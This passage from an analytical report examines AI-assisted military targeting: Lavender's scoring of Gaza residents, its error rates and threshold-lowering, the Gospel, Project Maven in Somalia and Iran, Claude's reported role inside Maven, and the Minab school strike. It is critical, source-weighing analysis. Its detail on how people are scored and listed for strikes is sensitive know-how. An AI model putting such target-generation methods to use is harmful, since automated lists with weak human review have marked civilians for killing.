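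Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine then produced 100 in a day. That would be a 730-fold increase over a rate that cannot have been normal, because Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014 alone. Kochavi was probably describing a quiet period or one slow category of target.

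*A mass assassination factory*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, cites officers who said the Gospel's recommendations included the private homes of suspected militants. One source from the targeting directorate said staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The number of targets had become a proxy measure, as the number of trucks had in Laos.

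It is less certain how much of the work the software does. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, at first doubted that any military would trust a program to produce finished targets. He thought it more likely that the Gospel found patterns in the data and people then created the targets. This is close to the IDF's account.

### Lavender and the scoring of people

Six intelligence officers gave the fullest description of Lavender in +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024). They said it rates almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. The software learns from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and then looks for their features in everyone else.

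Human Rights Watch infers the method from a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes is either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of both categories, such as spam and genuine email. This tool learns from examples of suspected militants and many unlabelled people, some of whom may also be militants, so it has no confirmed civilians to learn from.

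A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander describes a similar machine and suggests features that could raise a rating, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. It is not known whether Lavender uses these features. The officers reported that it mistakenly marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If so, the software was being trained to mark people like them.

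About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining why each person was listed. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target to make sure the person was a man, a check that would not catch men marked by mistake.

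*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Three officers said that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. Others said they confirmed a man only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Practice evidently differed between units, so +972 Magazine's sources may have accurately described their own work but not the whole army's.

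The two investigations also describe Lavender differently. Kingsley's sources described a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, and did not mention scores. Both descriptions could be right if a program rates people and the database stores the results.

### Finding a listed person at home

A third tool, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of listed people and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. +972 Magazine's sources said the army bombed suspected militants at home because they were easiest to find there. In earlier wars, the army had reserved such attacks for senior commanders.

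Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details. Kingsley describes a similar method without naming a tool. Software compared a phone's location with its owner's address, and when the two roughly matched, it recorded the owner's calls so that Arabic-speaking soldiers could check them. +972 Magazine's account does not include this listening step.

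A phone's location is weak evidence of where a person is, because people lend, lose and swap phones in wartime, and cell towers give only an approximate position. The information also goes out of date. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers last checked his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

### What 37,000 names and a 10% error rate imply

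According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak and was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean it wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Nobody has published how many of those people the military attacked.

If the sample contained 300 names, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The definition of "correct" matters more than this sampling error. The officers checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, which is a broader test than membership of its armed wing. If they counted a ministry employee as Hamas, they would have marked him as correctly identified.

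The longest list may not have been 90% right. That would mean 33,300 of its 37,000 names were correct, but +972 Magazine reported that Israel estimated Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had found nearly every member of both groups. More likely, the longest list used a looser definition, had a higher error rate, or both.

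A tool can classify almost every civilian correctly and still wrongly list thousands. Wrongly marking 3,700 of nearly 2.3 million civilians is an error rate of about one in 600.

At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 names on such a list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour a name, it would take about 18 years.

### How a lower threshold lengthens the list

To turn Lavender's ratings into a list, someone has to choose the lowest rating that puts a person on it. The head of AI at Unit 8200 said in his lecture that people make this choice: "We rank the results and determine the threshold".

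Suppose 30,000 of Gaza's residents are militants, and the ratings work reasonably well. The table, whose figures are all invented, shows what could happen as officers lower the threshold.

| Lowest rating on the list | People added | Added by mistake | Total on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 20,000 | 10% |
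| 70 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 | 35% |
| 60 | 40,000 | 37,000 | 80,000 | 64% |

The list doubles at each of these steps while fewer militants remain to be found, so a growing share of the new names are civilians. Lowering the threshold raises the share of errors whenever people with lower ratings are less likely to be militants, as the ratings are meant to indicate. But a threshold as high as 90 misses 20,500 of the 30,000 militants.

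An error rate therefore applies only to the threshold at which someone measured it. In the example, officers who checked a sample at 80 and then lowered the threshold to 70 would still believe 10% of their list was wrong, when 35% was. +972 Magazine's senior source, identified only as B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked changed all the time. He did not say whether anyone measured the error rate again.

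### The military's reply

The IDF disputes most of this. It told the Guardian, which published a parallel report on Lavender in April 2024, that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack.

A longer statement from June 2024, which the IDF was still updating in 2026, sets out the procedure. A trained analyst must independently examine any suggestion and decide whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the suggestion, and an operational commander decides separately whether to strike. The rules require forces to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, so they may not approve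 strikes by category. The IDF says that neither tool can be the only basis for identifying a target, and that both make analysts better informed and less prone to mistakes.

The IDF says that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians, that most of the munitions the IDF uses are precision-guided, and that it does not strike when the expected civilian harm is excessive. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It told the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but that its methods remained lawful. It also said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

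Both statements rely mainly on what the regulations require, while the officers described what they did. The IDF could be describing its regulations accurately even if some units spent 20 seconds on a name. Kingsley's sources partly support the IDF, since they also called Lavender a database and some of them verified targets carefully.

The IDF denies that it tries to predict who is a terrorist, but that is harder to reconcile with its officer's lecture about "finding new terrorists". It also says the Gospel only makes suggestions, which seems inconsistent with its spokesman's earlier remark about producing targets automatically. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

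### Whether targets or orders set the pace

The order loosening the limits on strikes came before the new target lists. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and had seldom accepted ten or more. A senior officer explained that the leadership believed Israel's existence was at stake and feared a second invasion from Lebanon.

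+972 Magazine's sources differ on how many civilian deaths the military allowed in a strike on a junior militant. One said 20 and another said 15. A source identified as B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and then rose again. For a few senior commanders, the military accepted more than 100 expected civilian deaths.

A second order, on 8 October, capped the number of civilians that all strikes combined could endanger at 500 a day. If each strike endangered 20 civilians, that would have allowed only 25 strikes a day. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar whom the reporters consulted, warned that officers might read the number as a quota to reach. The leadership removed the limit on 10 October.

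+972 Magazine collected the IDF's totals for the bombing. Daily rates calculated from those totals show how fast the bombing was compared with earlier wars in Gaza.

| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first five days | 5 | 2,687 | 537 |
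| 2023, next 30 days | 30 | about 12,300 | 410 |

The pace was highest in the first five days, more than a week before officers reportedly received permission to adopt Lavender's lists. Lavender therefore cannot explain the initial jump. The Gospel might explain part of it, because it could have added to the target bank between 2021 and 2023. But half of the targets in those five days were what the army calls power targets, mostly high-rises and public buildings, which an air force can find without scoring every resident. Sources who had worked on such targets said the purpose was to pressure Hamas through civilians, while the IDF said the buildings contained military assets.

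Officers said that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it used up much of its target bank within days, and the software mattered more after that. Five officers told Kingsley that many staff were then encouraged to propose a set number of targets each day, a demand much like General Clark's in Kosovo. The order of 7 October had made tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters possible targets, and analysts could not have researched them one by one. Without automated lists, the army would have had to bomb fewer of them or choose other things to bomb.

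The order created the demand for targets, and the software made it possible to meet that demand. The fear and anger after the attack are enough to explain the order. Commanders could also have widened the rules because they knew the software could fill the target list, but the sources contain no evidence of this.

Later in the war the air force ran short of munitions rather than targets, and the bombing slowed. One officer told +972 Magazine that "the targets never end", with another 36,000 waiting. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, about 600 a day, but fewer than 30,000 over the next eight months, at most about 125 a day. From November it was saving ammunition and tightening some of its rules amid an international outcry. Another officer said the army stopped bombing junior militants mainly to save bombs in case of war with Hezbollah, the armed group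 in Lebanon.

### Whether strikes changed the scores

No source shows that strikes raised Lavender's ratings. In a later RUSI article, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia found no indication that the IDF corrected its models while they were in use or learned from its strikes. +972 Magazine also reported that the army stopped assessing damage after strikes on junior militants. If so, the results of those strikes could hardly have reached the software. That would rule out some reinforcing feedback, but nobody would have discovered a mistaken identity and corrected the model either.

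Officers responded when the target list ran low. B. described lowering the threshold, and another source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In this feedback loop, strikes use up the targets, officers lower the threshold, and strikes continue. The loop returns the bombing to the pace commanders want without pushing it higher. It can still cause escalation in another sense, because each reduction widens the group of people whom forces may strike.

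The bombing could also have changed the ratings directly. If Lavender counts frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious, it would have rated people who had fled their homes as more likely to be militants. About 1.7 million people had been displaced by late November 2023, so a threshold set before the war would have flagged many more people. If officers instead took a fixed number of the highest-rated people, the displacement would have mattered much less, because it would have raised nearly everyone's rating. This is speculation, since the examples of phone and address changes come from a book that never names Lavender.

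But +972 Magazine's sources reported that the programs for locating people in their houses worked less well once the bombing had destroyed or damaged most homes and displaced almost everyone. This is balancing feedback, though American pressure and the shortage of bombs were also restraining the attacks at the time.

A reinforcing loop is more plausible in the method for estimating civilian deaths than in the ratings. According to Kingsley, the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its level before the war. Officers then typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If 60 people had lived in a building and half of the sector's phones were still active, the estimate would be 30 people, which is over the limit of 20. If power cuts or network damage then disconnected half of the remaining phones, the estimate would fall to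 15 and an officer could approve the strike, even though nobody had left.

Israel had cut Gaza's electricity supply, and the war had badly damaged the phone network, so this error could have occurred. No published record shows a strike that officers approved because of it. American special operations officers warned from November that the estimates were dangerously inaccurate. Eleven Israeli officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in post-strike reviews, which made it almost impossible to check the estimates against the results.

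## Project Maven in Somalia, Syria and Iran

In Gaza, officers used software to find more targets when the list ran short. The Pentagon developed Project Maven, its machine-learning programme, mainly to save time and staff. Working faster on each target adds strikes only when targets are in short supply, as they were in Gaza. Otherwise, staff could spend the time saved on more careful checks.

### From detection to approval

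Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow experiment. According to Newsmax, drones were recording large amounts of video, which analysts had to search frame by frame for objects that might appear only briefly. Google, the first contractor, withdrew after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, an American data company, later became the main contractor and built most of the Maven Smart System, the platform that American and NATO forces now use.

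Maven combines several kinds of software, though news reports often call the whole platform "AI". Image recognition marks objects such as vehicles in drone video and satellite pictures. Data fusion combines those detections with other information. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, says the system now takes in more than 179 data feeds.

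The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* gives an example from Iran of how Maven combines data from different sources. Someone writes on Telegram, a messaging app, that a missile launcher has just driven past their house. Maven can match the message with satellite data on emissions from Iranian military radios. The launcher then becomes a possible target, and Maven suggests a weapon. Officers can also see a forecast of the strike's damage and civilian harm on a map.

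Lawyers review the target, but the commander decides whether to strike. A former American commander told The Economist that lawyers advise on consequences and do not forbid a strike. Operations staff then put approved targets into an air tasking order, a flight schedule that typically extends two days ahead. After the strike, Maven can also help assess the damage.

The Pentagon later added language models so that staff could question the system in ordinary English. When the war with Iran began, it was using Claude, a model made by Anthropic, for this. The Economist reports that Claude was not used for geospatial tasks such as identifying objects, so it would not have been the software that recognised a vehicle or a building in a picture.

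### How much time each target gets

The best-known claims about speed come from exercises by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. About 20 soldiers reportedly did targeting work that had once taken about 2,000 people, and the corps set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development there, made a more modest claim. He said a classified study showed that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with one-tenth of the people. Outsiders cannot check that study.

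Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. A European general told The Economist that his side was moving from ten targets a day to 300 and hoped to reach 3,000. These figures describe how many targets staff and software can prepare, not how many strikes were carried out.

A thousand decisions an hour sounds like 3.6 seconds for each. But 20 people working at the same time would each make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. In general,

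time per target = people checking × hours worked ÷ number of targets

For 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the answer depends almost entirely on the staff.

| People checking at any moment | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours |

The formula applies separately to each stage of the work. A hundred analysts dividing 1,000 targets among themselves might have more than two hours for each, while a single commander who had to approve them all would still have 86 seconds per target.

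Checking can also start long before the day of the strike. Little's law, from the study of queues, holds that the number of items in process equals the rate at which they pass through multiplied by the time each one spends there. If forces strike 1,000 targets a day and staff work on each for two days, about 2,000 are in process at once. Forces could also strike 1,000 targets a day if each had spent a year under review. The number of strikes in a day is therefore not enough to work out how long anyone looked at a target, which would require duty rosters and computer logs.

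People may also spend less time on each target than they have. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, came to trust it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. This is automation bias, and it could occur whether a targeter has 29 minutes per target or 72 seconds.

### Somalia before and after Maven

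American special forces in Somalia received Maven at Baledogle airfield in December 2017. The United States had already been carrying out raids and bombings in the country for over a decade, mainly against al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that date. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published the study jointly with The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

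| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | |

Most of the extra deaths came from the extra strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The other 19 extra deaths came from a higher death rate per strike, and one or two very deadly strikes could account for all of them. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about 6 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so there were too few strikes to show that each one became more dangerous. There is no sign in the counts that strikes became safer either, and Shabibi stresses that he found no evidence that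 the software reduced harm.

Attribution is another weakness. Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, published a critique of how Airwars decides that a strike was American. Some alleged strikes rest on a single source, and some reports blame only unnamed international partners. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167 where the evidence is fair or the US military has confirmed the harm. The military has confirmed only five deaths. The new study gives a minimum of 104 for only four of those years, so it probably includes some weaker allegations.

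The strongest rival explanation is a change in the rules. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, commanders could now attack anyone they considered a member of al-Shabaab, while previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Other agencies had less say before an attack, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve one.

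Strikes also began to rise before Maven could have caused the increase. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's total. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year.

The rule change also makes the comparison less clear, because the new rules were already in force for about nine of the 24 months before Maven. A count of strikes in those nine months alone would better separate the effect of Maven from that of the rules. If strikes were already as frequent then as in 2018 and 2019, Maven added little to their frequency.

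Shabibi concedes that other factors contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the technology's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Maven, which was meant to find more targets and work faster, could explain the rise in strikes, but the new rules could explain it equally well. At most, the counts could show an effect on the number of strikes, because they don't record whether strikes changed what Maven later detected.

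The early software was also unreliable. Shabibi cites Manson's finding that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven into operations, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

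Hours of video did not prevent a fatal mistake in one strike from this period. On 1 April 2018 a task force watched a pickup truck, recorded when each "adult male" got in or out, and then attacked it. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) identifies two of the dead as Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. The Americans had mistaken the two of them for one man. The Pentagon's inquiry found that the task force had followed standard procedures. The strike falls in the study's second period, but there is no public evidence that Maven played any part.

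A similar comparison for recent years would be harder to make because the military's Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) takes its figure of 104 from the military's own count of strikes to the end of November.

### A vehicle in Barisha

The link between Maven and an attack is much clearer in the Syrian village of Barisha. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, with most of their surveillance focused on it. According to Manson's book, as Shabibi relates it, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

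A farm worker named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he had been in the vehicle with two friends who were driving him home from an olive press. Helicopters fired on them about 300 metres from the compound. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

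The observers had overlooked the vehicle, so the attack would probably not have happened without the software. Somalia's totals cannot show whether the same was true of any individual strike there. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and a more accurate detector would have found the same one. The mistake was about who was inside, which the detection could not determine.

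### The pace of the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Economist reports that they probably flew more offensive sorties that day than the roughly 1,300 that American forces flew on the first day of serious fighting in 1991 or 2003, when the United States had much larger forces in the region. American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Newsmax cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that after three weeks the American campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

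The Economist credits software with much of this speed, but preparation before the war also mattered. Israeli planners had already listed thousands of Iranian targets and the munitions each would need, and American staffs had compiled their own lists over decades. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. For a building already on a list, the software could speed up strike planning even if it had not found the target.

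The later pace suggests that the supply of targets no longer limited the number of strikes. If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, it could handle 10 to 17 times as many as American forces were striking. The extra capacity may have influenced which targets commanders chose, but it did not lead to thousands of strikes a day. Aircraft, munitions or orders must have limited the pace by then. If a reinforcing loop had been strong enough to raise the daily total, the total would have risen over those three weeks, but it fell by at least half.

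### How a school stayed on the target list

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

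An American intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times but never corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old.

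Old entries become a larger problem when forces strike many of them at once. Suppose that each year 1% of the buildings on a list of 1,000 turn into homes, schools or other civilian places. After one year without a fresh check, 10 entries would be wrong. After seven years, about 68 would be (1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.068). Striking faster does not raise that share, but it can weaken balancing feedback by leaving less time to learn from the first mistake. At 100 strikes a day, commanders who discovered an outdated entry on the first day could recheck the remaining 900 before attacking them. At 1,000 a day, they would have struck the whole list by the end of that day.

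Published death tolls differ.

| Count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist, in the first weeks | 175 | most |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | at least 168 | more than 100 under 12 |
| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg, October | more than 150 | at least 123 |

*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's breakdown of the dead: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. The prosecutor works for one side in the war, but his total is itemised and lower than the earlier ones, which makes it more credible. Newsmax reports an Iranian claim of 168 dead children, which probably mistakes the early total for the number of children.

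### What Maven and Claude did

Maven generated and ranked targets during the operation. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is hard to reconcile with The Economist's description of Claude's role as limited, although Claude could have ranked or summarised targets that other software and people had supplied. No published evidence shows that Maven or Claude picked out the school.

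Former military officials told Albergotti that people were to blame. The base was probably a deliberate target, one that staff had selected in advance, and reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for image-recognition software to compare old and new satellite pictures. It is unclear whether anyone did. An internet search might also have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

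Pentagon investigators reportedly took a less favourable view of the software. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites Bloomberg's finding that they blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI. Both accounts could be right, because the wrong entry came from people and reviewers may have trusted the system that displayed it too much to check it themselves. The published accounts do not explain what "over-reliance" meant in practice.

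### An inquiry without a published report

Preliminary findings in early March attributed the strike to outdated targeting data. A fuller investigation began that month and included interviews with service members involved, but CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Trump told reporters in June that "Mistakes are made", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*.

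By mid-October, officials were saying that the investigation had been all but complete for several months. Advisers to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had told colleagues that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. By the end of November there was still no sign of a release. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days cannot start while the investigation remains formally open.

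### Human approval and the staff who check

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI helped staff process vast amounts of information quickly while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The Economist also found that people approve each target in both the American and Israeli forces, except in extreme cases such as air defence against many incoming missiles. These statements are compatible with what happened at Minab, because a person can approve a strike based on a wrong database entry.

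At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That depends partly on how many people are checking, and the Pentagon had cut that number before the war. One official told The Economist that Hegseth had reduced the staff working on civilian protection across the Pentagon by 90%. The team within Central Command was down to a third of its earlier size, with the deepest cuts among those who worked on planning and in the cells that direct strikes.

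These staff help notice when a place on the target list has changed, as the school had. If a team shrinks to a third of its size while the number of targets triples, each target gets a ninth of the staff time, whatever software the team uses. Hegseth had also loosened the rules of engagement, so Iran presents the same difficulty as Somalia, because faster software and looser limits came together. The software did not require the staff cuts, and some of the hours it saved could have gone into rechecking old entries.

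## What writers conclude for recommendation systems in war

Several writers use the history of bombing to predict what recommendation systems will do. Put together, their claims make this argument:

1. Targeting tools increase the supply of targets.
2. A larger supply of targets leads to more strikes.
3. Staffs judge the strikes by measures that the tools themselves produce.
4. Faster procedures remove the people who would have objected.
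5. Recommendation systems will therefore tend to cause escalation.

If tools supply more targets and commanders strike them, the number of strikes rises. The claims about measures and objectors explain why nobody would stop the rise. But the effect would run only from the tools to the strikes unless the strikes also changed the tools' data.

### Whether more targets mean more strikes

Newer tools can produce more targets. Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones* summarises research on Gaza which found that AI increased the number of targets and sped up decisions. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Algorithmic Supply Chains* reports that the head of Israel's targeting unit boasted that his army did "not lack something to attack". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, Carnegie Endowment scholar Steve Feldstein named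 scale as the new feature of AI targeting in Iran.

But Feldstein also argues, in a podcast that Lawfare summarises, that AI targeting needs surveillance networks, data pipelines and strike capacity, which take decades and billions of dollars to build. An air force that bought only the software would gain few targets from it. The kind of software matters too. Wood and colleagues describe a program that translates and summarises intercepted speech, which gives analysts more to read but does not propose targets. They worry more about programs that do, because these let people hand over to software the decision about who might die.

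The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* defends the claim that supply drives strikes. It cites the "law of the instrument", the tendency to use a tool on unsuitable problems because it is available. This bias is plausible, but nobody has measured its effect on a bombing campaign.

Lucy Suchman, who studies how people work with machines, argues in an essay on Gaza that Israel's strategy first created a need for an unbroken stream of targets, and its military then designed the Gospel to meet that need. Noah Sylvia makes a similar point about Iran in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), where he says the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets. On this view, a commander who has decided on heavy bombing will look for targets with or without software, though he may run out sooner without it.

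The recent campaigns fit this view better than the law of the instrument. In Gaza, the software mattered most once the existing target list ran short, and in Iran, Maven could reportedly process many more targets than American forces struck. But Suchman describes a slower way for supply to create demand. Once a military has paid for surveillance, she argues, it wants to base decisions on the data, however doubtful they are. Testing this would require comparing militaries that invested in surveillance with similar ones that did not.

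### Who judges the results

Kevin Baker argues in *Kill Chain* that the American sensor network in Laos had no measure of success except its own output. This overstates the case. Aircrews supplied the truck counts and the CIA discounted them, so commanders had an outside check, although they could ignore it.

Baker gives a more convincing explanation of why they might prefer the number. He draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that organisations adopt numerical rules because numbers are easier to defend than personal judgement. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that current software steers commanders towards its recommendations by turning context-dependent assessments into thresholds and predictions.

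Suchman points out that the measure of success can change. Supporters of data-driven targeting used to promise accuracy, but in Gaza the Israeli military's spokesman said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". If a staff judges its success by the number of targets it produces, it will appear to succeed regardless of what the bombs hit.

Analysts have also used measurement to expose failure. INFORMS (2015), the American society for operations research, describes wartime research as mostly gathering evidence on whether existing tactics needed rethinking. Butt's study of British night bombing did this, but it did not lead to restraint, because the Air Staff responded by choosing larger targets.

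### Delay and the people who object

Baker mainly argues that people catch errors during the delays that reformers want to remove. He borrows the word "friction" from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, who used it for the mistakes and contradictory reports that upset every plan. Officers form their judgement by working through such reports, which takes time.

Baker adds that no set of rules fits every case, so organisations depend on people who notice exceptions. Organisations cannot easily admit this, because their authority rests on appearing to follow the rules. Reformers then mistake this unofficial judgement for waste. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, admires bee swarms, in which scouts pass on information without meetings or weekly reports. Baker replies that meetings let someone point out that a case no longer fitted its category.

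His best evidence is Fyfe's comparison of British and American shifts in Iraq, which cannot separate the effect of the slower pace from that of the stricter rules. The strike on the school at Minab fits his argument less well. The wrong entry stayed in the database for years and staff reviewed the building several times, so they had plenty of time to find the mistake. A longer delay on the day of the strike would have helped only if someone had used it to look at new evidence.

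Suchman's work suggests why a reviewer with enough time could still miss the school. According to Baker's summary of her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, plans look complete because they leave out whatever their categories cannot describe. The Minab file described a military facility, and nothing in it gave a reviewer a reason to check Google Maps, where the school was visible. Suchman asks what assumptions lie behind categories such as "persons of interest" in current systems.

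Her criticism applies to any formal procedure, including a card index. Nuclear planners in the 1950s did not use machine learning, and they still left fire out of their damage calculations. Recommendation systems make the problem worse mainly by letting forces act on more files before anyone discovers what is missing. A military can add a missing category only after someone has thought of it.

Officials can also remove potential objectors directly. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a programme that the Pentagon began in 2022 to reduce civilian harm. The programme hired about 166 people and set up offices to learn from past mistakes, but the department scrapped it under Pete Hegseth. Newcastle University (2026) adds that the Pentagon sidelined and fired lawyers who advised on targeting. Faster software may have made these cuts seem acceptable,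 but it did not require them.

Baker would accept much of this. He writes that people chose to shorten the kill chain, to treat deliberation as delay and to start the war, and that calling the result an "AI problem" gives them "a place to hide". Anthony King makes a similar complaint in a 2025 book, quoted in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), that writers have "fetishized AI as a technology" and ignored organisation. Escalation is therefore harder to predict from the software alone, since two militaries could buy the same system and organise its use quite differently.

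### Experiments on machine advice

Speed would do less harm if the remaining people could still recognise bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, choosing people of about the same age who had also attended university.

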